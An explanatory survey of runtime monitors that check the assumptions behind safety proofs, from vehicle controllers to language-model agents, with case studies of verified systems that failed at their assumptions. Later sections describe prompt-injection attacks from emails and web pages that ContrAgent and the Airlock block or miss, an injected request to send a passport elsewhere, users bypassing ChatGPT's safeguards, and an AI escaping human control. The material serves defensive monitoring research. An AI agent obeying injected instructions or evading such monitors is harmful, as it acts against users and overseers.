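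The difference between the contract's assumption and the weakest assumption can give warning before the vehicle is in danger. The contract assumes that the road allows a deceleration of 5 m/s², but at 10 m/s, with a report at 20 m, the vehicle is safe on any road that allows about 3.4 m/s². A road that allows 4 m/s² violates the contract but does not yet endanger anyone. If rain lowers the available deceleration by 1 m/s² per minute, about a minute and a half passes between the violation and the danger. If the vehicle turns from dry asphalt onto icy cobbles, there is no warning time. An engineer who replaces the contract's assumption with the weakest one gains tolerance for poor roads but loses the warning time.

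*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposed analysing a system to find conditions on its environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor efficiently. Seshia (2019) develops this idea in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, which asks for an assumption that a program can check in little time and memory, ideally a constant amount however long the run. To give warning, the assumption must also fail at least T steps before any harm. The best assumption is the weakest one with both properties.

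Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars, any of which might move into its lane. The self-driving car can stop within 40 m. Seshia concludes that it is safe if the nearest slow car drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s, and that the other three are too far ahead to matter. Seshia allows 2 s for the stop, but that is how long the car takes to cover 40 m without braking. Braking steadily, it takes 4 s to stop. In those 4 s, a slow car near the end of the braking distance could close the one-metre sideways gap by drifting at 0.25 m/s, so the 0.5 m/s limit is too high.

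Seshia considers such reasoning tedious to do by hand and describes an algorithm for finite-state systems. It builds a graph of every way the environment can force a violation, then finds the set of transitions with the lowest total weight that separates the starting states from the violations, using only transitions at least T steps before a violation. The assumption forbids these transitions, so a monitor only has to compare each state with the next. In a test with three cars on a small grid, car A had to keep car B in view or hand control to its driver. With T = 1, the algorithm produced three forbidden transitions, each of which would have let car C block the view one step later. The method does not scale to large graphs, and it uses a very simple model of the sensors.

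### The fallback needs a proof too

An alarm is useful only if the system can switch to a safer action. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complicated controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller with a safety proof takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. The complicated controller can therefore be an unverified neural network.

The simple controller has its own contract, with a weaker assumption. Suppose the delivery vehicle's fallback is to slow to 8 m/s, on the assumption that the road allows braking of at least 3 m/s². At 8 m/s, the vehicle travels 4 m before the brakes act and 10.7 m while braking, so it stops well within 20 m. But it is travelling at 10 m/s when the alarm fires. If it slows gently, at 1 m/s², it takes about half a second to reach 9.5 m/s, the highest speed at which it can stop within 20 m on such a road. If an obstacle appears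 20 m ahead during that half second, the vehicle may not be able to stop in time.

The fallback must therefore be safe when started from any state in which the alarm can fire, or any state the system can reach before the fallback takes effect. Here, the alarm has to come at least half a second before the road becomes that slippery. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the safe speed is 5.8 m/s, and a vehicle that detects the ice by sliding on it needs at least 33 m to slow to that speed. The operator therefore has to use an earlier signal, such as a thermometer reading, and keep the vehicle slow on freezing days.

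Stopping immediately is not always a safe fallback. A vehicle stopped in a traffic lane depends on the drivers behind it to stop in time, so the fallback's contract needs to state that assumption.

### ModelPlex: deriving the monitor from the proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand can choose the wrong condition. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank that must not overflow. A monitor that checks whether the level is below the maximum m raises its alarm too late to prevent an overflow. The right condition limits the inflow the controller may set next. If the level is x and the controller runs at least every ε seconds, that inflow may be at most (m − x)/ε. For example, if a 10-litre tank contains 9.8 litres and its controller runs every half second, the limit is 0.4 litres per second. If an unverified controller commands 1 litre per second, the monitor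 rejects the command before the tank overflows.

ModelPlex generates three kinds of monitor from a verified model:

- A controller monitor checks whether the verified model permits the command. If not, a safe default command replaces it.
- A model monitor compares successive measurements. In the tank, the new level should equal the old level plus the inflow multiplied by the time. A stuck valve would show up as a mismatch.
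- A prediction monitor checks whether the command stays safe if the physics deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. If the inflow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the limit in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

The derivation starts from the statement that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. A computer cannot evaluate this statement quickly, because the model contains loops and differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X transforms it, one proved step at a time, into plain arithmetic that implies it. When the arithmetic holds for two consecutive measurements, some run of the model leads from the first to the second, and the safety proof applies to that step.

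Mitsch and Platzer generated controller monitors for models from earlier studies. The monitor has 78 arithmetic and logical operators for a cruise control, 108 for a robot that avoids obstacles, and 163 for a system that enforces speed limits. The faster of their two procedures generated each monitor in 2 to 24 seconds. The new software could not yet handle all the equations needed for the other two kinds of monitor, and the older version produced a prediction monitor only for the tank.

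The guarantee also depends on a bound on how far reality deviates from the model, because a monitor cannot detect what happens between two measurements. For the delivery vehicle, a model monitor could check that the speed falls by at least 0.5 m/s in every tenth of a second of braking. It would detect ice within a tenth of a second, but that is still too late. Only a bound on how quickly the grip can change, or a signal that comes before braking, solves that problem.

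*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that cannot measure all their variables exactly. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on commercially available robots. The proof still assumes that the physical model is faithful, and the monitors check this assumption during operation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) places a monitor of this family, called a shield, between a learning agent and its environment. The shield guarantees safety only in "compatible" environments, and one condition for compatibility is that the shield's physical model allows for every change the environment can produce.

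### Missed and false alarms

Monitors based on indirect signals produce errors, and the safety claim has to account for these errors. A collision can happen in three ways: the assumption is false and no alarm comes in time, the controller fails although its assumptions hold, or the fallback fails after an alarm. By the union bound, the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the probabilities of these three events.

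Suppose the road is too slippery in 1 of 100 encounters with an obstacle, the controller fails in 1 of 10,000, and the fallback fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters after an alarm. At its normal setting, the rain monitor misses 5% of slippery roads and raises a false alarm on 3% of the others. At a more sensitive setting, it misses 1% and raises a false alarm on 20%.

| Per 10,000 encounters | No monitor | Normal setting | Sensitive setting |
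|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery road, no timely alarm | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Controller fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fallback fails after an alarm | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Upper bound on collisions | 101 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Encounters in fallback | 0 | 392 | 2,079 |

At the normal setting, three out of four alarms are false. At the sensitive setting, the vehicle spends a fifth of its encounters in fallback, and the fallback's own failures are the largest term in the bound. Making the monitor still more sensitive would increase the bound, because it could prevent at most one more collision per 10,000 encounters while sending the vehicle into fallback more often. With a worse fallback, the bound would start to increase at a lower sensitivity.

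The miss rate is also the hardest figure to measure, because only encounters with slippery roads count toward it. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of slippery roads, a test needs about 60 slippery encounters without a miss, which means about 6,000 encounters in total. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 30,000 in total.

### Combining uncertain monitors

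A monitor can output a probability that its assumption holds, rather than only raising an alarm or staying silent. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine these probabilities into a single confidence that a safety proof applies. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each, and use recorded data to calibrate each monitor, so that its assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where it outputs 80%.

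The simplest way to combine the outputs is to multiply them. Suppose the monitors give 95% for adequate grip and 60% for adequate visibility. The product is 57%. The average is 78%, which cannot be right if safety needs both, because it is higher than the probability of adequate visibility alone. If rain tends to spoil grip and visibility together, the true probability lies between 57% and 60%, so the product slightly underestimates safety. A shared cause has the opposite effect on redundant sensors, such as the camera and laser in fog, because multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

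The researchers tested the method on two simulated vehicles controlled by neural networks. In the first test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, but some hills were steeper than the proof assumed. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs one of its fins could jam. They measured how well the monitors separated runs that ended safely from runs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

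| | Car: separation | Car: calibration error | Underwater: separation | Underwater: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Monitor of the physical model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The product was better than either monitor for the car, but only slightly better than the best single monitor for the underwater vehicle. The assumptions were well chosen. When they failed, the car still ended safely in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%, so an alarm about an assumption usually meant real danger.

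Overconfidence is the dangerous error because it leads to missed alarms, so Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for it. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence on average. For the car it hardly helped, and in the worst range of outputs the stated confidence was still about 18 percentage points too high. One of the car's monitors became more conservative overall but less conservative when its stated confidence was at least 90%. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. Their mathematical bounds cover only two assumptions at a time and require a form of independence between them.

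### Learning where a component works

For a neural network, an engineer may have no written assumption to translate into a monitor, because nobody can state the conditions in which the network works, called its operational design domain. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to learn a monitor for these conditions without looking inside the network. The monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its domain. Its training data come from runs of the system, and the cases it gets wrong are used to improve it.

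Torfah, Junges and colleagues apply this approach to the taxiing network TaxiNet, using the open-source toolkit VerifAI to generate the data. The assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed for TaxiNet can also serve as a monitor, and it needs no training data. The system is safe if the network's estimates satisfy this assumption and the model of the aircraft is right. A learned monitor offers no such proof, but it can use signals that are not in the controller's model, such as the weather or the time of day. The learned monitor's error rates apply only to conditions like those in the simulator.

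In *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains* (2023), Torfah, Joshi and colleagues went on to learn several monitors that work together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also seeks to derive the operational design domain from data instead of from an expert's description.

### Temporal contracts for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads emails, issues refunds or books flights by calling software tools, and each call leaves a record that a monitor can check. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, inspects every call before the tool runs. Its contracts use simple tests, such as whether a call contains a certain recipient or how many transfers the agent has made. Temporal logic combines these tests into rules such as "no refund before an approval". A language model drafts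 the rules from policy documents, and people review them. ContrAgent checks calls without a language model, so the same record always produces the same verdict. When it blocks a call, it returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The service's rules permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

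| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Rules in the prompt blocked forbidden tasks 94% of the time with the stronger model but 45% with the weaker one, while ContrAgent blocked them 98% of the time with both. Newer models may follow prompts better, which would narrow the gap.

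ContrAgent is less effective against attacks. AgentDojo is a set of tasks in which emails or web pages contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent lowered the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, it identified legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. A version with rules learned from the attacks lowered the share to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks. Most of the remaining attacks involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor of tool calls could not block them.

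ContrAgent misses violations more often because it lacks a rule for them than because it misjudges whether an action succeeded. It detected 75.1% of 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that broke the rules, and would have detected 75.4% with perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded. In R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, it caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Recognising the ones it missed depended on understanding the meaning of what the agent did, which tests of tool calls cannot capture.

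Violation counts need interpretation because a single rule can strongly affect them. On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. When runs that broke a rule also count as failures, the figure is 0% in all three fields. Nearly all the runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Leaving out that rule raises the figures to 59%, 26% and 19%.

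These experiments test guarantees. ContrAgent's assumptions can cover tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. A contract for refunds, for example, can assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. But the formal examples include no assumptions, and the published results don't include how often an assumption failed. The monitor's ability to distinguish an agent's faults from its environment's in practice is therefore still untested. The monitor also has access only to what passes between the agent and its tools, so it can reject an authorisation in the wrong format, but not a well-formed one that the service issued by mistake. If a tool's result breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the agent but cannot undo what the tool has done.

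### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) requires the agent to supply a proof before each tool call that the call keeps the contract, whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and only then makes the call. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can act only through it.

In one example, a travel agency's AI agent books a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent cannot prove that it meets the minimum, and the Airlock rejects the call. The hotel then receives a 5, which is too low, and asking for the rating again returns the same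 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Because a false statement has no valid proof, the Airlock can block these actions without detecting the agent's motive or the trick in the email.

ContrAgent needs a rule for each kind of forbidden call, whereas the Airlock needs only the conditions to preserve and a model of what each tool can do. Under a total budget, for example, the agent can divide the money as it likes if it proves that each payment, including fees, stays within the limit. But somebody has to write the tool models, and the agent has to find the proofs.

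Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof relies on assumptions about the proof checker, the Airlock's software, the Airlock's isolation of the agent, and the accuracy of the tool models. A named party is responsible for each assumption. Because none of the assumptions is about the agent itself, the parties can examine them once and reuse the result for any agent. Recording who has to ensure each condition makes the obligation reading of a contract explicit.

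The proof assumes that each tool model is correct and cannot check this. The budget clause limits the spending that the Airlock records. In the booking tool's model, the agreed amount includes all fees. If a hotel adds a tourist tax on arrival, the family pays more than €2,000 even though every proof was valid. A monitor could compare the family's bank statement with the Airlock's record and report the difference, but only after the hotel has taken the money. To prevent the loss, the parties would need a payment card that refuses any charge above the recorded amount.

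## How verified systems have failed at their assumptions

The tourist tax example is invented, but real systems with valid proofs have failed in the same way, because something outside the proof differed from what the developers had assumed. Other systems failed because the specification was wrong, or because nobody had run the proof described in the documentation.

### Bugs around three verified servers

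*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with computer-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to look to their users like a single reliable machine, even when servers crash. Chapar is meant to provide a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which nobody sees an effect before its cause. For example, anyone who can read a reply can also read the message it answers.

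The verified code in these systems reaches the network and the disk through a thin layer of code called the shim layer. This layer is mostly unverified, so in contract terms it belongs to the environment.

The researchers read the source code and specifications, noted what each proof assumed and looked for ways those assumptions could be false. They also built a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors, all of which real operating systems permit. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they found 16 bugs in total.

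| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Chapar applies an update twice if the network duplicates a packet |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification lets a server execute one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reports success after the prover has crashed |

They found no bug in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the servers agree, although they spent more than eight months looking.

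Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Before applying an update, a server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. A late duplicate of an old update passes this check and can overwrite newer data. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if communication has the properties stated in their model. That is correct if the assumption is treated as a premise, but nobody had met the obligation to supply a network with those properties.

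Verdi's bugs included three in the code that saves data to disk and recovers it after a crash. A server saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another bug was that if the operating system failed to open the snapshot file, for instance because too many files were open, the recovery code proceeded as if there were no snapshot. The server then answered requests as if nobody had stored anything before the crash.

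One crash happened inside code generated from Verdi's verified source. When an offline server reconnects, the leader lists the log entries that server missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry. With more than 500,000 entries, the leader ran out of stack memory, which keeps track of unfinished function calls. The proof did not cover memory use. The returning server could crash one leader after another this way until the whole system stopped.

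Nine of the eleven bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had set out to prove only safety properties, and a server does not violate those by ceasing to respond. Many of these crashes are therefore consistent with the theorems, but they still matter to users of a system designed to survive crashes. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer. Its developers had proved, among other things, that every message fits into a UDP packet, a size limit that Verdi's developers had overlooked.

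### Specifications and tools that accept wrong programs

IronFleet's servers recognise a repeated request and execute it only once, but the specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the feature, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour leaves the application to handle duplicates. They added a code comment explaining this. Either way, an application that relies on IronFleet to remove duplicates is relying on behaviour that has not been proved.

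The other specification bug was in an example program that came with Chapar. It should have checked that anyone who sees the post "Uploaded" can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which could never fail because the program ran the check only if the post read "Uploaded".

Two of the tool bugs made IronFleet's verification worthless when they occurred together. The download contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then printed its usual summary, with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. The build program stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted every program, including one that asserted "false", and produced an executable file. The prover's logic was not at fault. A simple safeguard is to give the tools a false statement before each important build and confirm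 that they reject it.

Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It tests only the code and tools around the verified parts, which is much less work than testing a whole system. The three bugs it misses are the stack overflow, the faulty check in Chapar's example, and a verifier that reported success when the user interrupted it.

### The dispute over libcrux

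In 2026, a public dispute raised similar questions about libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen wrote in Rust. Cryspen's tool hax translates parts of the Rust code into F*, a language for computer-checked proofs. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024), in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, announced a verified implementation of the key-agreement standard ML-KEM. The work also helped uncover KyberSlash, a flaw in several other implementations that let attackers recover a private key by timing the program.

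In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two computers with ARM processors. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) traces the error to libcrux's fallback code for processors that lack an instruction used to speed up the hash function SHA-3. The instruction, available on some ARM processors, combines two numbers and rotates the bits of the result in one step. The fallback, which no proof covered, passed the wrong arguments, so every hash that depended on it was wrong, as were the keys and signatures computed from those hashes.

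*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code. One of them, a mismatch in byte order between versions for different processors, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another is in the counter that hpke-rs uses to give each encrypted message a different number. The counter was a 32-bit number, but the overflow check used a limit of 2⁹⁶ − 1, which no 32-bit number can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would have silently returned to zero and started repeating numbers, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

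The other four are in specifications and proofs:

- ML-KEM's decompression step turns a d-bit number x into xq/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest integer, where q is 3,329. A program rounds by adding half the denominator before it divides, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification adds 1,664, which is right for the compression step, where the denominator is q. For d = 4 and x = 0, the specification therefore gives 104 instead of 0.
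- The specification of ML-KEM encryption adds polynomials in two different representations without first converting one of them. The result is meaningless in either representation.
- A lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers states that each number fits into a single bit.
- For the signature standard ML-DSA, the specification of a multiplication is wrong, and proofs about the version for Intel processors take it as an axiom.

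Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan argues that a library can contain verified code and still have bugs, and that experience shows where they appear. The main evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from its 245,000 lines of verified F* code, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect the generated code to different platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for instance in how it handled byte order on platforms the developers had not tested.

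Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in libcrux, one in an unverified wrapper and one in a fallback he had written himself, which never ran on the newer ARM machines he tested. He noted that libcrux was still a pre-release version and promised to document more clearly what Cryspen had proved. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, answered the same day with the first three of the specification and proof faults. Its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes the first two as disagreements between a correct program and a wrong specification. The Rust code rounds correctly and converts the polynomial before adding it. The third is a false statement about a function that works. So none of the three made libcrux compute a wrong result, and Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means only the program.

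They do show that the proof was incomplete. A correct program does not meet a wrong specification, so anyone who tried to finish the proof would have failed and found the error. Both specification errors dated from August 2024 and went unnoticed because the build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. The false lemma went unnoticed for a similar reason. Its module was on a list of slow modules whose proofs the build skipped by default, and Symbolic Software found no script that turned the check on. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen reruns its verification whenever somebody changes the code. That is consistent with Symbolic Software's finding, because a run that skips a module's proofs still finishes without an error. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

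At d = 11, the wrong rounding constant is close enough to the correct one that both give the same answer for about two thirds of the inputs, including zero. Symbolic Software therefore overstates the error when it writes that the wrong constant gives a wrong answer for every input at each value of d that ML-KEM uses. A single test of the specification at d = 4 would still have revealed the error.

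Cryspen has conceded some of the criticism. It fixed the fallback in 2025, and Symbolic Software says it submitted fixes for the unverified code that Cryspen first rejected, then merged four days later. Cryspen also responded to Kobeissi's complaint that it had not warned users. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen filed its own security advisories in March and quotes Bhargavan as saying "we did not do great with these advisories". Bhargavan's reply does not address the counter in hpke-rs and came too early to address the three faults in the specification and proofs. It is unclear whether Cryspen has corrected those faults.

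Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both, but the developers managed them differently. Amazon documents the scope of its proofs more systematically and runs the proofs routinely. Kobeissi's later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), extends the criticism to hax, which translates Rust into F* in 35 phases. An error in any phase could produce a valid proof about a program that differs from the one users run.

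### Ariane 5 and the limit on a reused component

The best-known failure of an unstated assumption, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, involved no formal proof. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

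One of its calculations produced the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and the value exceeded the 16-bit maximum.

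Two further assumptions turned the overflow into an accident. The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware fault, which a backup can handle. But the backup ran the same software and failed for the same reason. The calculation also had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5. It continued into the flight because Ariane 4 had needed it to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, and the developers preferred not to change software that worked.

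Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, classify the Ariane 5 accident as a "reuse specification error". The maximum horizontal bias appeared somewhere in the documents but not in the code. They argue that the conversion routine should have stated this limit as a precondition. Any competent quality team would then have checked every call against the precondition and found that Ariane 5 violated it. They conclude that a contract would "probably" have prevented the crash. Jézéquel and Meyer add that tests with the check switched on might also have caught the error, although they accept that the flight software would probably have run without the check to save time.

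Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, objects that a written precondition helps only if somebody compares it with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference system, so the system's supplier lacked the data to make the comparison. The partners who had the data had already accepted that it did not matter.

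Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It applies to a routine that converts one integer to another, but the overflow happened when the program converted a floating-point number, before such a check would run. The precondition also lacks a lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too. Jézéquel later responded that the article had been much less ambitious than Garlington took it to be.

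The disagreement is easier to judge with a smaller example. Suppose the delivery vehicle's controller calculates its stopping distance in tenths of a metre and stores it as an 8-bit number, which can be at most 255. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 15 m to stop, so the controller stores 150. A manufacturer then puts the same controller into a vehicle that drives at 15 m/s and needs 30 m. 300 does not fit, and if the program keeps only the last eight bits, it stores 44, or 4.4 m. With a clause limiting the stopping distance to 25.5 m, the manufacturer would know what to check, but someone would still have to calculate the stopping distance at the new speed.

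Both sides are therefore partly right, because showing that E ⊆ A requires both the clause, which states the assumption A, and the trajectory, which describes the environment E. The Inquiry Board wanted every critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", which it thought would have exposed the mismatch. It also found that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the fault, and Garlington considers such a test the better remedy. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, likewise locates the cause outside the software, in a failure to establish what the new rocket would require of its computers.

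Unrecorded limits still occur in cryptographic software. OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, has separate versions of an ML-KEM routine for ARM and Intel processors. As Rakoczi explains in *RFR* (2026), the Intel version accepted a narrower range of inputs, but the check before the call did not enforce that range. All existing callers stayed within it, so nothing went wrong before the developers corrected the check. A new caller could have passed the old check and still broken the routine, but only on Intel machines.

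### How much the cases prove

People write about these systems because they failed, and nobody publishes a list of assumptions that held, so the cases show that a kind of failure happens but not how often. Fonseca and colleagues examined only three systems, all research prototypes, whose developers had little reason to polish the code around the proof. Kobeissi was looking for faults in one company's products, and both that company and Kobeissi's own sell security expertise.

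Finding nine of the thirteen bugs in unverified code is also weak evidence that proofs work. If 69% of the code were unverified, we would expect about nine of the thirteen bugs to be there even if the proofs had prevented none. Some of the nine were in hpke-rs and were unrelated to the verified algorithms. flyingpenguin reports that even within ML-KEM, Cryspen's build checks the proofs for only 58.4% of the deployed code.

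HACL* provides better evidence because Bhargavan gives the size of each part. The unverified C makes up little more than 1% of the code that users run, yet it accounted for most of the reported bugs. But Bhargavan gives no exact bug counts, and code that handles unusual platforms may be more error-prone than mathematical code even if neither is verified.

Comparisons with unverified systems also favour verification. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They caution against comparing totals, because these systems are larger and have far more users. They also cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, a verified compiler, while the other ten compilers averaged more than 30 each.

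Some parts of the trusted base hardly appear in these counts because nobody searched them. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, excluded the operating system and the hardware. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes a hardware flaw that affected seL4, an operating-system kernel. seL4 had been proved to let information move between programs only as its security policy permits. Five years after that proof, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in processors that lets one program infer another's secrets. *SoK* counts this as a violation of the proved property. However, the theorem is still true, because it covers only information that passes through storage and Spectre works through timing, though users have less protection than they may have thought.

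### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers now see many more claims of verification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, estimates that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. When proofs took years, a researcher's reputation and peer review gave some protection against trivial theorems. Keles wants developers to replace the phrase with a statement of which properties they have proved and what they trust. A reviewer can test such a statement with these questions:

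1. What happens if a message arrives twice, in pieces or not at all? Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, and its servers used an unreliable one.
2. Which resources does the proof treat as unlimited? Verdi's leader ran out of stack memory, and the counter in hpke-rs could run out of numbers.
3. Does verification fail if somebody disables a feature that users need? IronFleet still passed after researchers had switched off the removal of duplicates.
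4. Has anybody run the specification on inputs with known answers? In libcrux's specification, decompressing zero could give 104.
5. Does the routine build check every proof and reject a false statement? IronFleet's build program accepted "false", and libcrux's build skipped the slow modules.
6. On which machines does unverified code replace a verified or built-in operation, and do the tests run there? The author of libcrux's fallback had tested it only on machines that never used it.
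7. When somebody reuses the component, who compares its limits with the new conditions, and do they have the data? Ariane 5's supplier did not have the trajectory.
8. Can the same false assumption disable the backup? Both of Ariane 5's reference systems shut down because of the same overflow.

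## Which parts of a world model's boundary can be tested

The questions for a reviewer all come from already explained failures. A safety proof for an AI system also depends on conditions that have not yet caused a failure, and the system may deal with people, markets or living organisms as well as machines. The proof holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Any world model omits most of the world, and its boundary separates what it represents from what it omits. If engineers could write this boundary as a contract, each clause could have an owner and a test, like the clauses in the delivery vehicle's register.

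### Why make the assumptions explicit

Dalrymple and colleagues expect critics to object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Their most general reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, which can be wrong whether or not anyone writes them down. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, and users bypassed its safety precautions within a day. The release in effect relied on the belief that users would try roughly what the testers had tried. Anyone writing an explicit model of the users would have had to state that belief.

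Proofs and tests rely on different assumptions. A test stop on a real street includes the delay in the brakes even if the engineers never thought of it, whereas the stopping-distance formula v²/(2a) omits that delay unless someone adds it. A test can therefore reveal the effect of a cause that nobody listed, but only under the conditions that occur during the test.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible because of how the danger arises. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were fairly predictable. But a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while the AI needs to predict the results of just one plan that works. People may also be unable to read whatever model the AI uses, and an AI can cause harm by accident without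 any accurate model.

An assumption may hold only part of the time, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to record where each of its pieces applies. They also want the relevant pieces to be "auditable or monitorable at run time", so that a person can challenge them or a program can compare them with observations.

### How the kind of model changes the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. The levels also differ in whether the assumptions are divided into parts that someone can check.

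At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program. At level 1, a trained neural network simulates the world. Its users rely on a single assumption, that the whole simulator is right. They cannot easily split this assumption into clauses, because a black-box network has no separate part for friction or pedestrians. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models, and developers check whether the learning process gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust.

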